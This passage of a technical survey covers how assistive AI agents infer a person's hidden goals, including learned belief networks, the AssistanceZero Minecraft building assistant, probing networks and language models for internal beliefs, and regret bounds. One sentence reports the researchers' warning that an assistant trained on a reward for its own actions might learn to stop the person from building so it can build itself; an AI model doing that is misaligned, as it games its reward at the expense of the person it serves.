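A near-optimal planner earns 19.0. The likelier door may be the same after one clue as after five, so a network that receives only the likelier door lacks the information to decide when to stop listening, and it opens a door too soon. The network that receives only the latest clue, which was also trained for the worst case, never stops listening. In another problem, where every action was equally informative, the single best estimate did as well as the full posterior. Lee and colleagues report the best of several training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse than these figures.

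If the hidden parameters are continuous, the program divides their range into bins and keeps a probability for each bin. With ten bins for each of six parameters, the belief has a million entries. Lee and colleagues first compress the belief with a small separate network, so that a long belief doesn't overwhelm the visible state. On a problem with 1,000 bins, compression raised the return from 232 to 360. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) reduces what the network has to learn. It combines the recommendations of several experts, each of which solves the problem for known values of the hidden parameters, and trains the network to correct them using the belief. Without that correction, the recommendations can handle uncertainty badly, much as QMDP does.

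### Learning the posterior from labels

A network can also learn the posterior over θ, which removes the need for a likelihood function. The training program samples each simulated person's θ, so it can use that value as the correct label after any history. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this "task inference with privileged information" because θ is available during training and hidden afterwards. In *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019), Humplik, Galashov and colleagues train one network to predict the hidden task this way and another to act on the first network's output.

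The prediction network minimises the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true θ. In the breakfast example with 200 simulated people, 100 make tea on Monday, and 80 of those prefer it. If the network responds to a cup of tea with a probability $q$ that the person prefers tea, its average loss over these 100 people is

$$L(q) = -0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log (1-q)$$

This is smallest where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8, the same answer as Bayes' rule. In general, if $b$ is the true posterior after some history and $q$ is the network's prediction, the expected loss is

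$$-\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log q(\theta) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log b(\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the posterior, which training can't change. The second is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. A flexible enough network trained on enough simulated people therefore learns the posterior.

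Prediction also makes better use of data than a policy gradient. The robot's policy cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the prediction network can keep learning from interactions recorded much earlier in training, when the robot behaved differently. The policy gradient needs new interactions collected with the current policy.

Humplik and colleagues tested the method in four environments where simulated robots had to discover a target or a required speed from occasional rewards. In all four, the agent with a belief network trained on task descriptions did better than every agent trained without labels. In a harder task, a rolling ball had to visit tiles in an unknown order, with 704 possible sequences. A separate belief network also did better there than an *auxiliary head*, an extra output that predicts the task from layers it shares with the policy.

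Humplik and colleagues found one exception, in a simpler search for a target on a semicircle. There, the belief network didn't help PPO the way it helped their main algorithm, which stores old interactions and reuses them. They attribute this to the lack of stored data for training the predictor.

### Learning a belief without labels

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, learn a belief even when the training program has no description of the task. They replace θ with $m$, a short list of numbers whose meaning the networks work out during training. A recurrent *encoder* reads the history and outputs a mean and a spread for each number, which together form an approximate posterior $q(m \mid h_t)$. A *decoder* then takes a sample of $m$ and tries to predict the states and rewards of the whole interaction, including the part that hasn't happened yet. At each step, the two networks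 maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\big)$$

The first term favours values of $m$ that predict the interaction well. The second penalises changes in the belief, so the encoder changes it only when new evidence improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The policy receives the belief's mean and spread, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain. Zintgraf and colleagues found that the encoder didn't usually need to learn from the policy's rewards as well, and that training the two separately was faster.

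In a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, the trained variBAD agent searched unvisited squares systematically and came close to the Bayes-optimal strategy. By its third attempt, it matched an agent that knew the goal. On simulated running robots, only variBAD and RL² adapted within a single attempt. RL² did worse than variBAD on one task and learned more slowly and less stably. Because RL² is essentially variBAD without the decoder and prediction loss, the comparison helps show what those parts contribute.

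Unlike these agents, an assistive robot doesn't observe its rewards, so its encoder would have to rely on the person's actions. The decoder could still learn to predict rewards in simulation.

### Building a house the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues apply learned prediction to a much larger set of goals. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person builds a house from a plan only she can see, and an assistant helps her. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

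Here θ is the complete plan, which specifies the block at every position. The plans come from houses that people built when asked to build any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside for testing. The reward for a step is the reduction in the number of blocks the players still have to place or break, so a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. An assistant can help dig a foundation with little knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know a lot more to add decorations.

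There are about $10^{400}$ possible house plans, too many for any computer to store a probability for each. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which also builds with blocks, can store a probability for each possible shape because there are only two.

The algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, AssistanceZero, uses a recurrent network that reads the history and has four outputs, or *heads*:

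- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for each position, a probability for each of the ten block types in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

The goal head reduces the belief to 11,000 numbers by treating each position separately, which loses information about how positions depend on each other. For example, if the walls are either all stone or all wood, the goal head can give each wall position an even chance of stone or wood, but it can't represent that they must match. This doesn't affect the expected reward of placing one block, which depends only on the probabilities for that position. The network also recomputes every probability after each action, so when the person places a stone, it can raise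 the probability of stone along the whole wall.

### Five losses

Training adjusts the network's weights $w$ to minimise the average of this loss over all recorded steps:

$$\begin{aligned} L_t = {} & \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{search}}_t \,\|\, \pi_w(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(V_w(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log p_w(\theta \mid h_t) \\ & + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_w(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta \mid h_t)\big) - \lambda_5 \log p_w(a^H_t \mid h_t) \end{aligned}$$

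| Term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ | Moves the policy head towards the actions that the tree search preferred | 1 |
| $\lambda_2$ | Moves the value head towards the reward that followed | 0.01 |
| $\lambda_3$ | Trains the goal head on the true plan | 3 |
| $\lambda_4$ | Keeps goal predictions close to those made when the step took place | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| $\lambda_5$ | Trains the human-action head on what the person did | 1 |

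The $\lambda_3$ term is the log loss from the breakfast calculation, applied to each position in the house. Laidlaw and colleagues added the $\lambda_4$ term because the goal head overfitted to the houses it had most recently trained on. Without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% in a small test, though the margins of error overlap.

Only the value head learns directly from the sampled return $G_t$. The goal head can improve while the assistant stands still, because it predicts the goal from watching the person build, and the training program supplies the correct goal.

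### Searching with predicted people

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because the rules determine what follows each move and who has won. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero predicts both the person's actions and the reward.

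Each simulation runs much as in POMCP, the particle-based search. At every history $h$ already in the tree, the search chooses the assistant's action with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a) + c\,\pi_w(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(h, a')}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$

where $Q$ takes the place of POMCP's $V$. Unlike POMCP's score, this one includes the policy head's probability, which directs the search towards promising actions when there are thousands to choose from. The search also chooses the kind of action first, such as placing a block, and only then the position and block type.

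The search then samples the person's action from the human-action head and computes the new state. When it reaches a history that isn't yet in the tree, it uses the value head's estimate instead of playing randomly to the end. During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each of the assistant's actions. The more often the search tries an action, the more the $\lambda_1$ term raises that action's probability in the policy head.

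POMCP fixes one θ for a whole simulation. AssistanceZero instead draws the person's action from a prediction that averages over possible plans, then updates its goal predictions to reflect that action. If the predictions were exact, both methods would produce the same futures with the same probabilities.

To predict rewards, the search has to account for what the person's actions reveal. Suppose the goal head gives a 30% chance that a corner should hold stone and a 70% chance that it should be empty. If the assistant places a stone there, the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. But if the person places it, the goal head might raise the chance of stone to 95%, and the expected reward is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. AssistanceZero therefore scores the person's action with the predictions made after it. It scores the assistant's action with the earlier predictions, because the assistant can't see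 the plan and so its choice gives no evidence about the plan. Using the later predictions for both would give the same result on average, but would add noise from whichever human action the simulation drew.

### The comparison with PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero and several versions of PPO with the same simulated person, a network that imitates recorded players. They then tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses it had not seen in training.

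| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with a loss that encourages correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
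| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person finished more of the house while taking about a fifth fewer actions. The best version of PPO saved the person nine actions, and it needed a modified reward that counted only the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on this reward no longer solves the assistance game, and might learn to stop the person from building so that it could build instead.

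Turning off the search after training made no measurable difference. The trained network can therefore choose an action in a single pass, and the benefit of searching must have come during training. But the search in these tests ran only 20 simulations per action, about as many as Laidlaw and colleagues' hardware could run in real time, so a deeper search might still have helped.

### Why PPO failed

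Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO fails because it has to learn both to predict the plan and to act on its predictions from one very noisy reward. When they let a PPO network see the plan, it completed 99% of a house, on average, within ten minutes of play, so building itself isn't the difficulty.

Early in training, uncertainty about the plan discourages the assistant from building. If a block is either right or wrong, placing it earns a positive reward on average only when the chance that it is right exceeds one half. An untrained network is nearly always wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn from its rewards is to stop placing blocks. Once it stops, it gets little evidence that better-informed building would earn more. The reward also includes the results of the person's actions, which the assistant barely controls.

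If PPO's main problem were learning to predict the plan, training it on goal labels should help. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by adding a goal-prediction loss to several versions of PPO. The table shows the assistant's share of the house in the five pairs of versions that differ only in this loss. A negative share means the assistant's mistakes outweighed its correct actions.

| Version of PPO | Without goal labels | With goal labels |
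|---|---|---|
| No memory, own reward, block loss | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| No memory, own reward | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| No memory, shared reward, block loss | 0.3% | −3.0% |
| Memory, own reward, block loss | 0.0% | −1.1% |
| Memory, shared reward, block loss | −0.6% | −0.3% |

Labels raised the assistant's share by at most 0.6 percentage points, and they lowered it in three of the five pairs. Small differences in this table mean little, because the version with no memory and its own reward built 0.0% here and 3.5% in the main comparison. A gain as large as AssistanceZero's would still have been obvious.

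This rules out the simplest explanation, that PPO only lacked the labels, but not the broader diagnosis, because the labels trained an auxiliary head and PPO's policy had no direct access to its prediction. AssistanceZero uses its predictions directly to compute the expected reward of each action. In the rolling-ball task, Humplik and colleagues found that an auxiliary head did worse than a separate belief network, and that a predictor trained only on PPO's fresh data can learn poorly. A better test of labels without search would train a separate goal predictor on stored games and feed its output to a policy trained with PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run that experiment, nor did they train a search-based assistant without goal labels.

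They tested two reduced versions of AssistanceZero, one without the $\lambda_4$ term and one without memory. Removing memory cut AssistanceZero's share of the house from 25.2% to −0.6%, whereas PPO did slightly better without it. This fits the idea that PPO never learned to infer the plan from the person's past actions, which would leave it little use for memory.

AssistanceZero also had more training, with about 8.2 million game steps to PPO's 4.9 million, and reused stored steps. More training alone probably wouldn't have fixed PPO's performance, since it had settled into building almost nothing. The experiments show that labels, search and stored data work well together in this game, but not how much each contributes. The search probably helps a lot, because it averages over many predicted outcomes before recommending an action, while PPO learns from one outcome at a time.

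### Sixteen builders

Before testing AssistanceZero with people, Laidlaw and colleagues retrained it with a simulated person who builds at about the speed of real players. They compared it with two imitators, modelled on how companies train coding assistants and chatbots. One learned to predict the simulated person's next action from 10,000 games without seeing the plan, and acted when it was confident. The other started from that network and learned to imitate a human expert who had helped people build. The simulated person took 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the imitators, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

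Sixteen people took part in the user study. After building a house once for practice, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and the experimenters did not tell them which assistant they had.

On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the human expert 4.0 ± 0.5 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 ± 0.4 and the imitator 1.7 ± 0.3 (90% confidence intervals). They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). The gap between AssistanceZero and the imitator is large enough to be convincing even with sixteen participants, but the imitator had only nine recorded games with a human assistant to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues tried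 540 combinations of training settings to make the most of those games. They didn't test an assistant trained on people's ratings, the usual next stage in training a chatbot, because they found it unclear how people should rate a single action, such as a step to the left.

Participants were most impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. No one programmed this response, but a good belief update would produce it, since one broken block is strong evidence of how high the whole wall should be. The participants had a transparent plan of the house on their screens and always knew what they wanted, so the study doesn't show how the assistant would do with someone who makes design decisions partway through building.

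### Later work

Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents a public demonstration, based on the same setup, of an assistant that learns from people's play. The demonstration isn't a controlled replication, and Gensyn no longer actively maintains it.

*MindZero* (2026) tests a helper in a smaller building task, where a person wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours. The helper has to propose possible goals itself at every step instead of choosing from a list. If it settles on a goal too late, there is little left to help with, but it can also lose a lot by committing too early to the wrong goal and then having to change course.

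*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the assistance POMDP to conversation. It assumes a fixed model of how users write messages and treats the user's intent as θ. The reward for meeting that intent comes only when the conversation ends. The assistant can end the conversation by acting on the request, so it must weigh asking another question against acting on its current beliefs.

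## Whether a trained policy carries a belief inside it

Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant has an output that predicts the finished house, so an engineer can see what it predicts at each position. Most recurrent policies have no such output. If one of them serves tea on the Wednesday of the breakfast week, an engineer who inspects its hidden state finds a long list of numbers rather than the probability of 0.94 that a belief tracker would show.

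Defenders of policy learning think the belief is somewhere in that list. Chan describes his trained network as tracking the state implicitly, and some theorists argue that a fully trained network performs Bayesian updates in its memory. Critics object that people can't check or correct a belief they can't read. Qiu, Sha and colleagues favour training in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), but accept that explicit methods are easier to interpret and could be more robust.

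This dispute involves three claims. The first is that an engineer can decode a belief from the numbers in the network's memory. The second is that the policy uses the belief, so that changing it changes the action accordingly. The third is that the belief stays correct after histories unlike those in training. A network could satisfy any one of these without the others.

### What the memory has to keep apart

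A recurrent policy chooses its action from its memory, so two histories that produce the same memory also produce the same action probabilities. If the best action differs between the two histories, as it does in the breakfast week between two teas and one of each, the policy loses reward after at least one of them.

The memory also has to record differences that don't yet affect what the robot should do. The breakfast robot should watch on Tuesday regardless of which drink the person made on Monday, but on Wednesday it needs to remember Monday's drink. An optimal policy therefore needs a memory that separates any two histories that call for different actions now or would call for different actions after the same later events.

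This is less than a full posterior. By Thursday the robot's belief in tea may be 0.94, after two teas, or 0.80, after two teas and a coffee. It should serve tea on both remaining days in either case, so it doesn't need to remember which case it is in. The best plan also doesn't show how reliable the person's choices are. If people follow their preference on 75% of mornings instead of 80%, two teas justify a belief of 0.90 instead of 0.94. The best plan for the week is the same, so a network could follow it perfectly without storing either number.

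Other tasks need a more detailed memory. When the person in the assistive bandit follows win-stay-lose-shift, the robot can work out each unseen payout from its last pull and her next suggestion. To play optimally, it has to count these inferred successes and failures for every arm. In a sample game from Chan and colleagues, the trained robot's pulls almost match those of the near-optimal Gittins rule, which requires knowing the payouts. So the network's memory must have held something close to these counts, at least in that game. Chan and colleagues inferred this from the robot's behaviour and didn't examine the memory itself.

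### Reading a belief from the memory

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, looked inside recurrent networks trained on 14 small tasks with known Bayes-optimal solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits in which the network received its rewards as input. Each episode lasted 20 steps, with hidden parameters drawn from a prior. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agents.

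Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the recurrent network's memory into the state of the Bayes-optimal agent, which for coin flips is a count of heads and tails. They then had the Bayes-optimal agent act on the translated state. Its outputs closely matched the recurrent network's, which is good evidence that an engineer can decode the belief from the recurrent network's memory in these tasks.

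But successful decoding can be weak evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs. In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could also recover the Bayes-optimal state from untrained networks, often about as accurately as from trained ones. They suspect that a large random network produces a different pattern of numbers for nearly every history, so a flexible decoder can learn which pattern goes with which belief even though the network has learned nothing about the task.

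Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network with Q-learning and repeatedly estimated the mutual information between memory and belief during training. In one task, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor 50 steps long and has to remember it until a junction, where the cue determines which way to turn. The maximum possible mutual information was 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits earned the highest return. Information and return had a correlation of 0.82 in this task and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four others. This supports the claim that the belief can be decoded from the memory, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the belief, since training could raise information and return separately.

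Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the memory held more information about the relevant variables and less about the added ones. An assistive robot may likewise lose information that its overseers later want. If the simulated people's taste in sugar never affects the reward, an engineer shouldn't expect to find a belief about sugar in the trained network.

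These results may not carry over fully to policies trained with PPO. Lambrechts and colleagues note that a Q-network has to predict returns, which generally requires more information than choosing the best action. They expect similar results for policy-gradient methods but didn't test those methods.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, keep no recurrent memory, but their internal activity can still contain a belief. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examines transformers trained to predict sequences from a process with hidden states. In one case, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern on a plane, and weighted sums of the transformer's internal numbers reproduced that pattern closely. A weighted sum is a much simpler decoder than a second neural network, so it is less likely to be computing the belief itself. This study also shows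 only that a belief can be decoded, because its transformers make predictions and don't choose actions to earn a reward.

### Learning from a Bayesian assistant's guesses

Qiu and colleagues study a task much closer to assistance. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then sees which one the user wanted. Here θ is the user's taste in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and there are 624 possible users. An explicit Bayesian assistant can compute the exact posterior for comparison.

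Qiu and colleagues trained three models in two ways. In one, the model learned to give the correct answer, the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call *Bayesian teaching*, it learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
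|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The Bayesian assistant went from 58% to 81%. Before training, the models were barely better than chance and hardly learned from the user's choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit as much from the training.

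Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses works better than training on correct answers, probably because the guess depends only on the history and is therefore easier to learn from the 6,240 interactions that Qiu and colleagues used. The correct answer after a given history varies from one example to the next, because users with different tastes can make the same early choices and then want different flights. With unlimited data, a model should also learn from correct answers how likely the user is to want each flight, just as a network can learn the posterior over θ from labels.

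They also had the simulated user ask the models directly about its preferences, for example how much it cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from these answers were generally better than the models' own, so the answers contained information about the user that the models didn't fully use when making recommendations. *BayesBench* (2026) describes a similar gap with film ratings. After seeing a user's ratings, language models could often infer which of four profiles the user matched, but they didn't reliably use the profile to predict the user's rating of another film.

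### Changing the belief

To find out whether a policy uses its belief, an experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the action changes. Mikulik and colleagues came close by running their translation in reverse, putting the Bayes-optimal agent's state into the recurrent network's memory. The network's outputs then didn't always match the Bayes-optimal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues think the network also remembers unnecessary details, such as the order of the coin tosses, which a count of heads and tails can't supply. If they are right, those missing details could explain the mismatch, and the test doesn't show whether the network uses its belief.

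Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, ran a more direct test on the flight models from Qiu and colleagues, mainly Gemma. They collected 500 cases in which the Bayesian assistant had a strong belief about one feature, such as that the user likes low prices, and averaged the model's internal activity over them. They then blended this average into the model's activity while it processed another user's choices. If the model uses its belief, its recommendation should change when the Bayesian assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. The injection score in the table gives equal weight to these two kinds of case.

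| Measure | Trained on guesses | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement if an explicit formula acts on the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Score after injecting a belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Score after injecting the other model's version of the belief | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The recommendations of the model trained on guesses depended largely on its belief. Injecting random numbers of the same overall size barely changed them, so the effect came from the belief's content. Replacing the model's decision step with the explicit formula gained only 0.02, so most of its remaining errors come from the belief.

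Tsvilodub and colleagues could also decode a belief from the model trained on correct answers, though a less accurate one. But that model's injection score was close to chance, and the explicit formula made much better use of the model's belief than the model did. Decoding alone would have shown that the two models' beliefs differ in accuracy, but not that the models use them differently.

Even in the model trained on guesses, the effect of injecting a belief depends on the layer. The belief could still be decoded from the upper layers, but injecting a different one there did not change the recommendation.

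These experiments partly answer the objection that nobody can correct a trained policy's belief. An engineer can change one, but this is harder than in a belief tracker, where the engineer replaces a single number. Changing the model's activity at one word and one layer did nothing, so Tsvilodub and colleagues had to intervene in eight layers and at more than thirty positions in the text, and the recommendation was still often wrong.

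### After unfamiliar histories

Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior after any history that is possible under its assumptions, however rare. A network learns from the histories that come up in training, which depend partly on its own policy. Suppose the breakfast robot sees two cups of tea, then breaks down on Wednesday and Thursday, and the person makes coffee on both days. A belief tracker returns to 0.5. This history is rare in a network's training because, late in training, after two teas the network almost always served tea from Wednesday on, so she had no chance to make coffee.

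Lambrechts and colleagues tested something similar by replacing some or all of a trained agent's actions with exploratory ones. The agent's memory contained less information about the belief as the actions became noisier, but it still contained some when every action was exploratory. Mikulik and colleagues ran networks trained on 20-step episodes for 30 steps, and the networks still behaved much like the Bayes-optimal agents. Both results are encouraging, but they cover only mild changes within the same tasks.

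Qiu and colleagues tried larger changes. After Bayesian teaching on flights alone, Gemma's final-round accuracy rose from 37% to 66% when recommending hotels, and from 54% to 73% when recommending real products in a simulated web shop. With 500 human participants choosing flights, the models trained this way kept improving from round to round and did better than the explicit Bayesian assistant. These tests show that useful behaviour carries over to new settings, but not that the models' beliefs are correct there. In the web shop, nobody could compute the correct posterior for comparison.

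Language models without this training are less reliable. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that their belief updates can be roughly Bayesian but get worse over long interactions. According to the review *Everything Is Prediction*, their predictions also depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, even when it shouldn't matter. By contrast, both trained flight models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined gave about equally accurate recommendations when the earlier rounds were reordered.

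Perfect training wouldn't remove the problem. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew the uncertainty it faced. Its training doesn't reward it for recognising when a situation is outside the range it trained on. The paper proposes changing the training so that agents respond to such gaps in their knowledge.

A belief is also hardest to check where training is most attractive, in tasks whose posterior is too hard to compute. Mikulik, Lambrechts, Tsvilodub and their colleagues could all compare with an exact or closely approximated posterior, but a designer working on such a task cannot. The designer can still train a decoder on the simulated people's known θ and check its probabilities. Among simulated people to whom the decoder gives an 80% chance of preferring tea, about 80% should prefer it. This would check the decoded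 belief only for people like those in the simulator, and the designer would still have to change the memory to find out whether the policy uses the belief.

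## What each approach costs in data and computation

Researchers call a method *sample-efficient* if it needs little data. For an assistive robot, the term could refer to the simulated episodes the designer runs before the robot meets anyone, the computation the robot does for each decision, or the interactions it needs with the real person. These three amounts can differ greatly for the same robot. Chan and colleagues trained their bandit assistant on 25 million simulated rounds. It then needed only one pass through a small network for each decision, and it had 50 rounds to help each person.

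### Breakfasts with the real person

Suppose one team builds the breakfast robot as a belief tracker and another trains a network. Both teams assume the same prior and the same 80% habit, and both find the Bayes-optimal policy. Each robot watches on Monday and Tuesday, and on Wednesday only if the first two cups differ, which happens 32% of the time, so each watches 2.32 breakfasts on average. This number depends on how informative each cup is and how much reward the robot loses by waiting, which are the same for both robots.

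The network was trained on a vast number of simulated people, but this doesn't make it learn faster from a real one. In other problems, several plans may tie for best, so the two robots might watch different numbers of breakfasts but still earn the same reward on average. Without such a tie, if the robots use different numbers of real interactions, they have different assumptions or at least one of them isn't optimal. QMDP, for example, stops watching after Monday and earns 3.9 over the week instead of 4.06.

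Both teams also need data from real people to learn that 80% is about right. Laidlaw and colleagues fitted their simulated person to recordings of real players, and a planner using the same human model would have needed the same recordings.

### Learning without a prior

A prior and a human model reduce the number of real interactions a robot needs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an assistant can achieve without either. In each of $T$ rounds, the person observes θ, which may change from round to round, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. The two have to develop a code in which she uses her actions to indicate what she wants and the assistant learns how to respond.

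*Assistance regret* compares their total reward with that of the best fixed code, chosen with hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $\pi_H$ assigns an action to each θ, $\pi_A$ assigns a response to each action, and $r_t$ is the reward the pair received in round $t$. The comparison is with the full reward of the best code when α = 1 and with a fraction of it when α is smaller.

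With 20 values of θ and five actions for each player, there are $5^{25}$ (about 3 × 10^17) possible codes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each of the person's actions. The person's best policy is then to pick the item worth most to her under the current θ. Adding an item helps less when the menu already offers a lot, since a second way of asking for tea is worth nothing. Mathematicians call functions with this property *submodular*, and for problems of this kind, fast algorithms can reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum.

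The paper gives algorithms for both players whose regret, measured against 63% of the best code's reward, grows as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on how she can specify a new menu with a sequence of actions, regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds. With five actions each, there are 3,125 menus, so a sequence of five actions is enough to specify any of them.

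Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm that is fast in every game can guarantee low regret against more than 63% of the best code's reward. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard. The limit applies to any fast method, whether it plans or uses a trained network.

The first guarantee is of little use for short interactions. Its main term includes a factor that depends on the number of actions and equals 25 when each player has five. With the unstated constants set to 1 and the logarithm ignored, $25\,T^{3/4}$ is larger than $T$ until $T$ passes 390,625. No pair can lose more than one point per round, so the bound is uninformative before then. Actual learning could be much faster, since the bound covers the worst case.

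The assumptions also differ from those of the breakfast problem. The assistant sees the reward after every round, and the sequence of preferences can't depend on what the players do. The person must follow a prescribed algorithm, which plans a joint code from her past preferences and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The paper leaves open the breakfast robot's case, a long interaction with one fixed preference. That robot can stop watching after two or three cups because it knows how the person chooses and that her preference won't change.

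### A planner and two networks

Chan's thesis tests a planner and two trained networks on the same assistance problems. The planner is POMCP, the tree search with particles, modified so that it never receives the reward. One network is recurrent. The other is *feedforward*, meaning it has no memory, and it instead receives counts of how often the person and the robot have taken each action. Chan trained both networks with PPO. Each interaction lasted 15 rounds.

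In the tea-and-coffee problem, POMCP with 500 particles and the recurrent network both came close to the best possible result with three kinds of simulated person. The recurrent robot adapted its plan to each:

- When the person learned her preference from one taste and then always followed it, the robot served one drink, watched once and took over.
- When she would otherwise have stuck with the first drink she tried, the robot served her both drinks before it watched.
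- When she followed her preference only 80% of the time, the robot served one drink and watched at least twice.

The feedforward network didn't solve the problem adequately, and Chan doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the counts leave out the order of the drinks. Suppose the robot has served coffee once and the person has made tea once. If the coffee came first, she tasted it and then chose tea, so she probably prefers tea. If the tea came first, she chose it at random. A robot that always serves a drink on the first morning never faces this ambiguity, so the counts are enough to carry out the best plan. But an untrained network acts almost at random and sees both orders, which may have made the plan hard to find.

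The planner did much worse in a bandit with four arms. In this version the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm or lets the person pull one without penalty. The table shows the average total reward over 15 rounds. The *knowledge gradient* learner chooses arms by their expected payout and by how much one more pull would improve her later choices.

| Simulated person | Alone | With the recurrent robot |
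|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 8.48 | 9.94 |
| Greedy with noise | 9.19 | 9.42 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.24 | 9.38 |
| Knowledge gradient | 10.17 | 10.25 |
| Gittins index | 10.25 | 10.25 |

Each average comes from 100,000 games and has a standard error of about 0.01, so the four gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The Gittins learner could not improve, because 10.25 is the highest average any player of this bandit can achieve.

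POMCP improved the result only for win-stay-lose-shift and made it worse for the other four. The robot could always have let the person pull, so an accurate planner would never have left her worse off, and this planner's estimates must have been poor. Chan suggests that θ may have been too large, since it now consists of four payout probabilities instead of one bit. The belief also has to cover what the person remembers about past payouts, and 2,000 particles can run out quickly. If each of her choices has a probability of about one in four, only about two particles remain after five choices, unless the program adds new ones.

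This result is weak evidence against planning in general. Chan noticed the problem early and then concentrated on the recurrent network. The thesis doesn't report POMCP's scores, how many futures it simulated per decision, or how long each decision took. A search with ten times as many particles might have done much better, though it would have taken longer.

### Paying once or at every decision

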